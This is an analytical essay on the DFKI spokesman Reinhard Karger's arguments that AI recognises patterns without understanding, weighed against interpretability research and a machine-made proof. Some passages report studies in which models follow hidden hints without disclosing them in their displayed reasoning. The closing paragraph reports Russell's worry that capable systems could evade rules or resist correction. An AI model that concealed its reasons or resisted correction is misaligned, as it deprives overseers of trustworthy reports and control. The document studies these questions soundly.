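# Reinhard Karger on what AI can and cannot do

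## Who is Reinhard Karger, and what does he mean by calling AI a tool?

Reinhard Karger is a German theoretical linguist and long-serving spokesman of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). For years he has explained artificial intelligence (AI) to non-specialists in lectures and, since 2024, in three long essays for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily. He holds that AI is a tool that recognises patterns, often astonishingly well, without feeling or understanding anything. He addresses this argument both to companies that promise thinking machines and to people who fear them.

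Karger, born in 1961, came to AI from the humanities. He studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal, worked as an assistant at the chair of computational linguistics at Saarland University and joined DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993, according to *Reinhard Karger*, a short biography from the media congress Medientage. He became spokesman in 2011 and joined the supervisory board in May 2022. His essays reflect this background, drawing on Kant, Hume, Habermas and the anthropologist Michael Tomasello far more than on computer science.

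It is unclear whether Karger is still a spokesman for DFKI. DFKI's *Press Contact* page listed him as Corporate Spokesman in May 2026, with Andreas Schepers as head of communications in Berlin. One of DFKI's news pages gave Karger as the contact in March 2026, but by June DFKI had replaced him there with Schepers, under the same title. This change is weak evidence that Karger has left, because the two men seem to have shared the title. DFKI was already using it for Schepers in May 2024 and has elsewhere called him "Co-Corporate Spokesman". In June 2026, Karger's name also still appeared under DFKI's interview with the chief executive, *Research on Artificial Intelligence for everyday life*.

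DFKI is a non-profit limited company, founded in 1988, in which public bodies and private firms work together. Karger's lecture slides of April 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch* (Karger, 2019), gave it 1,000 employees and a research volume of 49 million euros, and described its finances as "Projektgeschäft – keine Grundfinanzierung" (project business without basic funding). DFKI has to win its money project by project, unlike institutes that receive a standing public budget. It has since grown to about 1,560 staff (DFKI, 2025). Its 2026 magazine, *How AI orients to the real world*, lists public funding and industrial development contracts as DFKI's sources of income. The federal research ministry, five federal states and several technology companies have seats on its board.

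Karger speaks for DFKI, which depends on research contracts, and when he calls for investment in more reliable AI, he is calling for the kind of work DFKI does. He and the same magazine both promote "hybrid" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. This overlap is a reason to examine his argument closely, though hardly a reason to dismiss it. He was already making the argument in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

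The arguments worth examining are in texts Karger wrote himself, rather than in what he tells journalists as a spokesman. These texts are the 2019 slides, an afterword to the 2020 science fiction anthology *Wie künstlich ist Intelligenz?* ("How artificial is intelligence?"), and essays the FAZ printed on 2 January 2024, 6 January 2025 and 12 January 2026. The slides contain headings, figures and links, but not the talk that went with them.

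### The digitisation of knowledge skills

Since at least 2019, Karger has defined AI as the digitisation of human knowledge skills ("Wissensfähigkeiten"). He gives this definition its own slide in the lecture and repeats it in all three essays.

*Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* (Karger, 2024) gives reading, writing, arithmetic and speaking as examples of skills. *Chatbots are not conversation partners* (Karger, 2025) defines knowledge as what people know about facts, history, culture, society and technical procedures, and a skill as the deliberate use of that knowledge to reach a goal. The goal may be the person's own or the community's, so the person has to weigh goals against each other.

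The longer version of the definition raises a problem that is harder to see in the shorter one. If a knowledge skill includes choosing and weighing goals, and machines have no goals of their own, as Karger also holds, then no machine has digitised a complete knowledge skill. Machines have digitised only the part that doesn't require having goals. Karger would probably accept this, since it is close to what he means by a tool. But his definition then describes an aim that existing AI only partly meets.

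The definition of AI as digitised human skill identifies where the skill came from but sets no upper limit on how well a machine can perform it. A pocket calculator digitises arithmetic and beats every human being at it. Karger accepts this, and in *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (Karger, 2026) he calls the calculator the gold standard that AI should reach, because people stake a mortgage on its results.

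### Weak and strong AI

Next to the definition, the 2019 lecture compares two kinds of AI. "Strong AI" aims to create something comprehensive, artificial and human-like, ultimately with a machine consciousness. Karger calls it the homunculus, after the artificial little man of the alchemists. "Weak AI" concentrates on particular abilities and on digital assistants that help people reach their goals more easily or with better results. The slide also carries the labels "Hollywood" and "Singularity" (the supposed moment when humans lose control of machine intelligence), which presumably refer to strong AI, and "billion-euro market" and "Multiplicity", which presumably refer to weak AI.

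"Weak" is not meant as an insult here, since the point is to judge a system by the help it gives. Others at DFKI use the word the same way. Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director there, defends a positive notion of weak AI in an interview with Müller in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*.

The distinction between weak and strong AI leaves out a possible kind of system. Weak AI is an assistant for specific tasks, and strong AI is an artificial person. A system that could do most intellectual work across many fields but had no inner life would fit neither description. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, was asking whether a suitably programmed computer has a mind, and two categories may be enough for that question. They are too few for the question of how capable machines will become, because a machine might be very powerful and still be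 "weak" in Karger's sense. So even if all of Karger's arguments against machine consciousness succeed, they do not by themselves show what weak AI will be unable to do.

Karger seems to have distinguished early between what a machine is and how much it can do. His 2020 afterword in *deep future* says that machines cannot have consciousness, "Punkt" (full stop). It says they have no self, no will, no greed for power and no capacity to suffer, only the duty to function. Yet it closes by recommending a principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, which AI researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The two statements are compatible because the principle concerns only what AI can do.

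### From Aristotle's tool to "tool realism"

The 2024 essay traces the idea of a self-acting tool back about 2,350 years, to the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle imagines a tool that works on command or even anticipates the command. If such tools existed, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. Karger reads this as an egalitarian, if elitist, social utopia.

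That is a generous reading. The passage comes from a discussion of slavery in which Aristotle counts the slave as a living tool. He mentions the self-acting tool to explain why masters need slaves, since shuttles do not weave by themselves. Still, the quotation helps Karger because it shows that, at least as people have long used the word, a tool can act without step-by-step guidance. This matters more now that software "agents" carry out tasks with many steps. In its 2026 magazine, DFKI describes AI that can plan, coordinate and manage larger workloads, which makes it fairly close to Aristotle's self-acting tool. DFKI concludes that human oversight and the means to intervene become key.

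Karger says that tools widen what people can do and make work easier without abolishing it. With older tools, it was clear who had done what. AI makes this less clear because it performs in areas that people had thought of as their own, which leads them to ask again what is human. Karger advises being "more modest and more demanding at the same time".

The phrase "tool realism" comes a year later, in the 2025 essay, where Karger uses it twice. He first uses it after denying that silicon chips are electronic brains or minds, and adds that this is neither quibbling nor defeatism about AI. The second time, he contrasts it with storytelling and stock-market hype. A tool realist therefore doesn't read a mind into the machine because it performs well, or play down its performance because it has no mind. A tool realist asks what a system does dependably, for whom, and who can check the result. For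 example, someone who reads English well but writes it badly can get help from machine translation into English and see when it has gone wrong.

Karger had already applied this discipline to fiction. His afterword praises the anthology's stories for doing without miracles such as aliens, faster-than-light travel or remote control by thought. AI in such stories yields "Wissenswerkzeuge" (knowledge tools), which amplify people's physical and mental abilities. He writes that these tools may be powerful as in a dream or as in a nightmare. He then raises possible futures as open questions. Robots might do the lifting so that home carers have time for people again. Cameras might cover every public space and really cut crime, and citizens might feel safer and not object. Would anyone then miss civil liberties? The second case shows that calling AI a tool does not mean calling it harmless. The machine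 has no desires in either case, and the danger in the surveillance story comes from how a state uses an effective tool.

### Rules, networks and language models

What kind of tool AI is depends on how people build it, and there have been two main approaches. In the older one, symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit rules. The computer scientist Rolf Drechsler, who heads a DFKI research area, gives a simple example in a conversation with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. People can see exactly why a program with this rule has classed something as a chair, but the program fails on bar stools. The world has more exceptions than anyone can write down, and disappointment with this approach led to the first "AI winter", a period of frustration with the whole field.

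The other way is sub-symbolic, which today mostly means using artificial neural networks. Developers show the network many pictures, some with chairs and some without, rather than telling it what a chair is. The network turns each picture into numbers, passes them through layers of simple calculations and produces a guess. When the guess is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the numerical weights in those calculations to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network recognises chairs that weren't in those pictures, including bar stools. What it has learned is spread over millions or billions of weights, and no single weight stands for "leg" or "seat".

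According to Karger, a symbolic system derives its result step by step from stated premises, so a person can follow the steps and find the faulty one. A neural network gives a result that is possibly correct. Users can test how good its results are but cannot retrace how it reached them. Karger grants that networks recognise speech, translate and identify objects better than rule-based programs ever did, but still considers symbolic systems unbeaten at step-by-step logical reasoning.

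A large language model is a neural network that processes text. Software first splits the text into short pieces, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write an answer, the trained model calculates these probabilities, software picks a likely piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Further training on good sample answers and people's ratings turns the model into a chatbot.

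In the 2026 essay, Karger calls such models probabilistic pattern recognisers that now also generate. This is a fair account of the basic mechanism, but it leaves out what a network may have to learn about the world to predict text well. Much of the dispute over machine understanding is about that learning.

### The lecture of April 2019

In his 2019 slides, more than three years before ChatGPT, Karger applies his view of AI as a tool to particular cases. Their title says that AI and human beings are unbeatable together. Karger begins with the excitement about AI, using charts from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field. Between January 2015 and January 2018, the number of active AI start-ups in the United States grew 2.1-fold, while the number of start-ups in general grew 1.3-fold. The share of press articles on AI with a positive tone rose from 12 to 30 per cent within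 the first half of 2016.

After the definitions, Karger gives the briefest summary of his view in a slide that pairs "pattern recognition" with a smiling face and "understanding in context" with a sad one. Slides headed "False Negatives" and "False Positives" follow. A false negative is a miss, such as a tumour that the software overlooks, and a false positive is a false alarm. Any pattern recogniser makes both errors, and adjusting it to reduce one usually increases the other. Which error is worse depends on the situation, so someone who knows the situation has to decide.

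Karger then turns to headlines from January 2018, which announced that an AI system from the Chinese company Alibaba had beaten humans in a Stanford reading test. He sets a passage from the test beside them. According to several scholars cited in the passage, the story of Martin Luther posting his theses on the church door has little foundation in truth and is based on remarks by Philipp Melanchthon, who was probably not in Wittenberg at the time. The answer to each test question is a stretch of words in the passage. Asked whose remarks the story is based on, a system has to find the words "Philipp Melanchthon". It doesn't need to know what a theologian is, or notice that the passage casts doubt on a famous event. Karger's comments on the example are lost, but the contrast between headline and passage is clear enough, and it is a sound criticism of the headlines. Alibaba's system had beaten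 humans by a fraction of a percentage point at locating answers, which requires much less than reading does.

Karger's most detailed case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a human operator at the wheel struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Karger quotes at length from the preliminary report that US accident investigators issued that May. The car's sensors registered the woman about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. It relied on the operator to step in, but the system had no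 means of alerting the operator.

Karger then calculates whether the car could have stopped. He estimates the braking distance with a rule of thumb from German driving lessons, in which one divides the speed in kilometres per hour by ten, squares the result and halves it. He compares this with the distance the car covered in 1.3 seconds. However, he makes a mistake in converting kilometres per hour to metres per second, which requires dividing by 3.6. His figure is what dividing by 3.2 would give.

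| | On the slide | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 69.2 km/h | 69.2 km/h |
| Speed in metres per second | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Distance covered in 1.3 seconds | 28.1 m | 25.0 m |
| Emergency braking distance | 24.0 m | 24.0 m |
| Margin | 4.2 m | 1.0 m |

The car could still have stopped in time, but with only about a metre to spare. At that speed it covers a metre in about a twentieth of a second, and real brakes need longer than that to take hold. If the interval had been 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3, the car would have had 23.1 metres, which is too few. So the corrected numbers do not support a confident claim that braking would have prevented the collision, but they do support the weaker claim that it would have made the impact much slower. The rule of thumb assumes a deceleration of about 7.7 metres per second squared. At that rate, even with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit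 her at roughly 24 km/h instead of the actual 63 km/h (39 mph).

The slides also repeat the operator's statement that she had not used her phones before the crash. The investigators' final report, which came out after the lecture, contradicts this. It identifies the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

The crash only partly fits the slide with the two faces. The changing labels illustrate pattern recognition without a grasp of the situation well, since a person who sees something large moving into the road brakes first and classifies it later. But the software eventually reached the right conclusion, and a human decision kept it from acting. Human and machine together were far from unbeatable here, because Uber's engineers had guarded against false positives, where the car brakes for nothing, and had left false negatives to an operator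 who was not looking.

Karger's next slide, headed "Synthetic data", names a DFKI department in Saarbrücken. Synthetic data are training examples made by computer simulation. They let developers train a network on situations that are too rare or too dangerous to film, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

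## Why does he say that machines do not understand?

Karger thinks that no number of simulated crossings would make a network understand what the woman with the bicycle is doing. He gives a different argument for this in each of his FAZ essays. The first is about feeling and social life, the second about assertion, and the third about drawing conclusions. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without the others being wrong.

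### Feeling and joint attention

The January 2024 essay starts from child development. The anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who compares human children with apes, places the decisive difference between them at the end of the first year of life. From about nine months, a child follows its mother's gaze to a toy and grasps that both of them are attending to it. Tomasello calls this joint attention and its arrival the "nine-month revolution". As Karger retells it, the child also concludes that its mother's expressions mean what its own would mean, because her wishes and motives are like its own. This develops into a lifelong ability to take other people's perspectives.

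The child can reason from its own case only because it feels something itself. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, for example what fear is like for the person who has it. Adults predict one another in the same way, according to Karger. They know joy, anger and disgust from the inside, and they assume that someone with a given goal will probably do what they would do. The argument then runs:

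1. Social intelligence, the understanding of other people, requires qualia and the perspective-taking that grows out of joint attention.
2. Machines have neither. Eye-tracking software can work out what a person is probably looking at, but it does not share that person's attention.
3. Therefore machines cannot attain social intelligence.

Tomasello's work shows how children come to understand others, but not that this is the only way. If social intelligence means predicting and explaining what people do, a system might learn it from the enormous number of descriptions people have written. If it means sharing what others feel, the first premise is close to true by definition, but then the conclusion sets no limit on how well a machine can predict people. Karger seems to want such a limit, since he says these differences bear on the upper limit of what machines can achieve in principle. That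 is hard to reconcile with his 2020 afterword, in which he recommended against strong assumptions about upper limits.

The second premise is also weaker than it sounds. Karger supports it by saying that nobody currently has a promising way to explain feeling in physical terms. But that is true of brains as well as machines, and it justifies uncertainty rather than the word "unattainable".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, has a small set of internal patterns that it can report and reason with, much as people can with their conscious thoughts. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything. One of the experiments supports Karger. When the researchers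 suppressed these patterns, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person waiting for dreaded news. Claude's descriptions of its own feelings and of other people's seem to come from the same mechanism, which is a reason not to treat a chatbot's account of its own feelings as testimony.

Anthropic also invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suspect that appeals to qualia often hide a belief in some extra ingredient that only brains possess. In the same collection, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors see evidence that some information in Claude is "access conscious", meaning that the model can use it freely in reasoning and report. They treat whether the model feels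 anything as a separate question and remain very uncertain about it.

The suspicion about a hidden extra ingredient only partly applies to Karger, because in his 2025 essay he rejects Descartes' separation of mind and body and describes a self that needs air, water, food and closeness. Dehaene and Naccache come close to this view, since one of their reasons for caution is that Claude has no body that could give signals of pleasure or pain. Karger's premise is stronger when he bases it on bodies and needs. It then fits today's chatbots well, but he gives no argument that it must hold for every machine anyone could build.

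### Assertion

In January 2025 Karger turned from feeling to conversation. People trust one another from the start when they talk, and he thinks they can do so because anyone who asserts something claims that it is true, expects agreement and is liable for it, intellectually and sometimes by contract. A listener who doubts it can ask for sources and reasons.

1. A conversation partner makes assertions and answers for them with reasons.
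2. A chatbot generates probable sequences of words and claims nothing.
3. Therefore a chatbot is not a conversation partner, even when its output happens to be true.

Karger sees a social danger in users mistaking chatbot output for assertions. A year later he summarized the point in a heading, "Chatbots assume, humans assert". But by his own reasoning chatbots don't assume anything either, because assuming is also an attitude and he says that chatbots have no intentions.

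Several philosophers reach his conclusion for a different reason. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to assert something. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people dealing with it must be able to sanction it, since assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model with only basic training fails the first requirement. After further training for correctness it may meet the first, but it still fails the second. On this account, even a chatbot with perfect answers would not be asserting anything, because nobody could sanction it. The argument is close to Karger's point about liability, but it does not depend on his point about probability.

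Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI to make assertions by proxy. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is refundable, the airline may have asserted it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* disputes this solution, arguing that people cannot make sense of their exchanges with a chatbot unless they attribute responsibility to the chatbot itself. On this view, either we must broaden the notion of responsibility or the chatbot's output is not real speech.

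Williams and Bayne (2024) hold a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*. They take seriously both the view that chatbots assert and the objections to it, and they propose treating chatbots as "proto-assertors". The Potsdam linguist Schlangen (2025) is nearer to Karger. In a keynote lecture he argued that assertion requires personhood, that language models are not persons, and that they therefore produce only "loose talk". He also shows in his slides that someone already convinced that language models assert could reverse the argument and conclude from the same first premise that the models are persons.

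So other serious scholars share Karger's conclusion, though the question is not settled. His practical worry doesn't depend on whether machines understand. When a chatbot gets a dosage wrong, the user cannot hold it accountable, and whether anyone else is accountable depends on the law and the company behind it.

### Reason

Karger takes the terms of his third argument from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* of 1781. Sensibility receives impressions, understanding brings them under concepts, and reason draws conclusions from principles. Karger writes in the January 2026 essay that people experience reason as an inner dialogue.

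Much is possible without understanding. A fly dodges a hand because it correctly classes something large and fast as a threat, without needing to think about hands. A doctor who spots a possible tumour on a scan is also recognising a pattern, after years of supervised practice, so Karger finds it unsurprising that software trained on millions of scans can do the same. Explanation requires reason. Gravity explains why an apple falls, but no law of nature explains why a week has seven days, which requires knowing the history of a culture.

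1. Understanding what one says requires reason, the ability to draw conclusions from principles and give grounds for them.
2. Neural networks, including language models, only recognise patterns. They have something like perception and classification but no reason.
3. Therefore they produce plausible sentences without understanding the content.

Kant's vocabulary causes some confusion because Karger compares networks to what Kant called understanding, then denies that they understand in the everyday sense. His examples also don't adequately support his claim. A chatbot readily answers the questions about the apple and the week because the answers are in its training text, and most people likewise learned the history of the week from a book or a teacher. To tell reasoning from recall, one needs both questions that require an intermediate step and a way to look inside the model while it answers.

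Gurnee and colleagues had both. A language model's internal state at each layer of its calculation is a long list of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers identified the pattern in those numbers that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word later. They could then see which words were active inside the model but absent from the text, and swap one for another without changing anything else.

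Researchers gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it continued with 8. The word "spider" did not appear in the text, but its pattern was active partway through the network. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

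Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" pattern simply has some "8" mixed into it. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in the order the calculation requires.

These results contradict Karger's 2024 claim that neural networks work "without identifiable cognitive intermediate steps". The researchers identified such steps and changed the result by changing them. The method is far from complete, though. In a broader test, the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across many kinds of question, and only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded. According to the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic.

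The same study also contains some of the best evidence for Karger's view. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these patterns throughout, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but Claude still wrote fluently. It was also about as good as before at finding answers in a given passage, the task in the Stanford reading test that Karger criticised in 2019. He was right that neither fluent text nor a high score on that test is evidence of reasoning, but the model does work in steps when a question calls for it.

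The evidence on planning is similar but more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, had Qwen-3 models of five sizes continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the smallest always produced "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made the "an" answers worse, and amplifying those features corrected many failures. However, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal state of models in three families at the end of a couplet's first line, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information at that point. Because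 a network can contain information it does not use, experiments that change the internal state are stronger evidence than those that only read it.

Karger's second premise is too sweeping, then. Still, putting two known facts together is a modest achievement beside what Kant meant by reason.

### Displayed "thinking"

Many chatbots write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the companies label this text "thinking" or something similar. In his 2025 essay, Karger says this display entertains the user but is "an act of disinformation", because the system does not think.

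Experiments partly support him. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which researchers add a hint about the answer to the question. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Other studies it summarises found that the written steps tend to reflect how the model reached its answer when the model needs those steps to get the answer right.

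In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, was genuine and how much was performance. They used probes, small programs that read a model's eventual answer from its internal state while it is still writing. On easy recall questions, the probes could read the answer long before the text revealed it, so much of the reasoning written after that point was performance. On hard science questions, the reasoning was genuine. The text backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. Stopping the model once a probe could predict the answer with high confidence shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the easy questions and up to 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

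Gurnee and colleagues found another sign that written steps can help a model reach its answer. When they suppressed the internal patterns, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. Karger's criticism is therefore fair for many easy questions but wrong for hard ones, where the model reaches the answer partly through writing.

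People can't reliably report how they think either. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which people invented explanations for their own behaviour, and compare these with a language model whose explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. This is compatible with Karger's idea of assertion, because someone can defend a claim with good reasons and be mistaken about how they came to believe it. But a machine's reasons may then also be good, even when they misdescribe its computation.

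### Permanent and removable limits

Karger does not think that all of these limits will last. In the 2024 essay he calls social intelligence unattainable for machines but says that the development of "cognitive machine intelligence" could succeed. Taken together, the three essays suggest this division:

| What machines lack | Karger's view |
|---|---|
| Feeling, needs, attachment | Permanent |
| Perspective-taking and social intelligence | Permanent |
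| Assertion | Unclear |
| Reasoning and justification | Removable, by joining networks with explicit rules |
| Reliability | Removable, and the main goal for research |

The difficulty is in the middle row. In 2025 Karger lists mutual perspective-taking among the things an exchange of knowledge presupposes, which would exclude machines for good. Yet in the same essay he wants to develop them into "partners" in such exchanges, and he looks forward to machines that understand language and justify what they say. The quotation marks around "partners" suggest that he noticed the difficulty, but they don't resolve it.

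The 2026 essay has a similar gap. Karger says there that a chatbot's reasons are not really reasons, because the system does not intend them as such. He proposes greater accuracy as the remedy, but that would not supply the missing intention. His standard for accuracy is the pocket calculator, which makes no assertions and gives no reasons. By his own example, a tool can be fully reliable without being a conversation partner, so the argument from assertion is little help in judging how useful AI can become.

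### A machine-made proof

A hard test of the removable limits came in November 2026. It involved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and his colleague Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 about polynomials, which are sums of products of variables. The conjecture covers polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the squared change in the value when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture says that if the value varies appreciably, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the degree d, however many variables there are.

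If a quantum computer queries its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly affect that probability. If the conjecture holds, the number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T. Quantum computers would then have no exponential advantage in the number of queries needed to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

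The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) gave the problem to its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system built on ideas from earlier mathematicians and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, accepted it. The final version shows that the influence is at least roughly 1/d⁶. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof himself but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, from MIT and Stanford, had already written an exposition.

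Karger wrote in January 2026 that a chatbot "has no access to reasons" and produces only what a human might take for a reason. But a proof consists of reasons. A reader can ask why any line holds, and the specialists who asked found answers. The proof is also more than "possibly correct", Karger's usual description of what neural networks produce. He is right that probable words don't make a conclusion correct, but that doesn't mean a system built on probabilities cannot find a correct one.

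Lean is a symbolic program, so the result also fits the hybrid design Karger recommends, but the work was divided differently. In his 2025 plan, the language model handles the wording of the input and output, and the symbolic part does the inference, deduction and checking. In PSI's case, the system built on a language model found the deduction and Lean checked it.

A certificate alone would not satisfy Karger, because he asks for reasons that people can follow. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the result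 for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The November proof met Karger's demand for comprehensible reasons, but the October proof shows that a certified proof may not do so at first.

His best reply is that none of this required anyone to feel anything or take responsibility for a claim. A proof is valid or invalid whoever produces it. PSI announced the theorem, and PSI and the mathematicians who checked it would have had to answer for a mistake. With that reply he can keep his first argument and most of the second, but he has to give up the third for mathematics. His position is easier to defend outside mathematics, because Lean can check a proof about polynomials but not an explanation of why a week has seven days.

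## What does he say about machine morality and the fear of AI?

Unlike a proof, which is valid whoever produces it, an action needs someone to answer for it. In the January 2024 essay, Karger argues that a machine can never take on that responsibility. He bases his view of morality, rights and law on the claim that machines feel nothing, which he defends by appealing to qualia and joint attention.

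### Why machines cannot be moral agents

Karger begins with the purpose of morality. People's needs, desires and goals centre on themselves, and morality is how they keep these in check for the sake of the group. They have internalised the group's resistance to greed. Following Tomasello, he adds that people can test an action by giving others' interests the same weight as their own. He then quotes Sigmund Freud, who wrote in 1939 that ethics restricts the drives, and David Hume, who wrote in 1751 that morality would stop regulating people's lives if they lost all warm feeling for virtue and all disgust at vice. The argument runs:

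1. Morality restrains drives and works through feeling.
2. Machines have neither drives nor feelings.
3. Therefore nobody can sensibly address a moral demand to a machine.
4. Something that feels nothing cannot suffer, and therefore has no rights of its own.

Karger writes that a machine does not even have a right to electricity, and that people may take it apart or melt it down. He considers ethical questions about AI a matter for developers, providers, users and regulators, not for some "moral machine subroutine".

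Freud's view implies that a machine without drives doesn't need morality, while Hume's implies that a machine without feelings can't have it. But both were writing about human beings. Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so his psychology doesn't cover a machine that acts without passion. The passage Karger quotes also gives only one side of a debate. In the next paragraph, Hume suspects that reason and feeling work together in almost all moral judgements.

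In 2026 Karger relies on Kant, who held that morality comes from reason and binds every rational being, human or not. Karger hopes that machines will one day reason. If they do, a Kantian would have to ask whether moral demands apply to them, and Karger would probably answer that they still have no will. His argument would then depend more on machines' lack of will than on their lack of feelings.

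Developers can also train a system to behave in line with moral norms, whether or not anyone could blame it for failing. Karger's argument does not rule out this more modest kind of machine morality. Two weeks after his third essay, the philosopher Markus Gabriel (2026) said in an FAZ article that he preferred to speak of "ethical AI" rather than the "ethics of AI". Gabriel wants AI to help people solve their moral problems by technical means, for example through social networks that follow ethical principles from the start. These networks do not need software with a conscience, so he and Karger disagree less than it seems from their vocabulary.

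### Law in place of conscience

Karger wants specifications, rules and laws to steer machines, since conscience cannot. He calls this "high-resolution positive legality". Positive law is enacted law, as distinct from what is morally right. "High-resolution" presumably means that rules for machines must be far more detailed than rules for people.

Article 2 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects a general freedom of action, so people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Karger warns against applying this principle to machines, because doing so would overlook how far they exceed people in strength, endurance and speed. He gives no example, but the cameras in his 2020 afterword provide one. A person may stand in the street and notice who walks past. This does little harm because nobody can watch every street day and night, whereas software with enough cameras can.

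Article 2 supports his argument more than he mentions. It limits people's freedom by the rights of others, the constitutional order and "the moral law", so it presupposes that people can recognise a moral limit without a statute for every case.

Detailed rules tend to leave gaps, though. The programmers who tried to define a chair found more exceptions than they could write down, and legislators who try to define harmful conduct have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Human law works partly because most people behave decently even where no rule applies, and Karger has ruled this out for machines. He could close the gaps by letting a machine do only what a rule expressly permits, but that would make general-purpose systems much less useful, and he does not say whether he wants it.

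He also does not say how to divide responsibility among developers, providers, users and regulators. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors did not criminally charge the company, whose engineers had disabled emergency braking, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Karger's principle that responsibility lies with people is compatible with both that outcome and the opposite one.

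### Dystopia and the single criterion

Karger hopes that these distinctions will free readers from both marketing promises and dystopia. In the 2020 afterword, he treated fear mainly as a social problem. He wrote that constant forecasts of upheaval can make people nervous and melancholy, and that this mood can then turn into anger at technology, "with or without yellow vests" (a reference to the French protest movement). In 2024 he called the prospects mostly good. In 2026 he left open whether the rapid growth in AI results and investment would end in a "socio-cultural downward spiral" or in growth for the common good.

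Yet Karger also warns in the 2024 essay, as an AI safety researcher might, that people must keep the difference between human and machine abilities in view, or a single optimisation criterion could lead to "social disaster". An optimisation criterion is a quantity that a system makes as large or as small as it can. The system will sacrifice anything the criterion leaves out, even for a small gain. If a hospital sets its scheduling software only to minimise the average waiting time, the software will put short appointments first and may keep postponing the few patients who need long ones, who are often the sickest.

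Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long warned about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective too well. More than 1,500 universities use the AI textbook he co-wrote, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026). In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026) that he saw a 75 per cent chance of the AI investment bubble bursting because revenues would not justify the spending. He considered the other 25 per cent worse in a way, because the breakthroughs would then arrive and produce systems more powerful than people, which nobody knows how to control. He added that people at AI companies put the chance of human extinction in that case at 10 to 50 per cent. Such figures are personal judgements rather than measurements, and their spread shows how little anyone knows about the risk.

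Karger and Russell agree that a machine can do great harm without malice. Karger expects detailed rules and explainable systems to prevent the harm, but Russell fears that a sufficiently capable system would find ways around the rules or resist correction.

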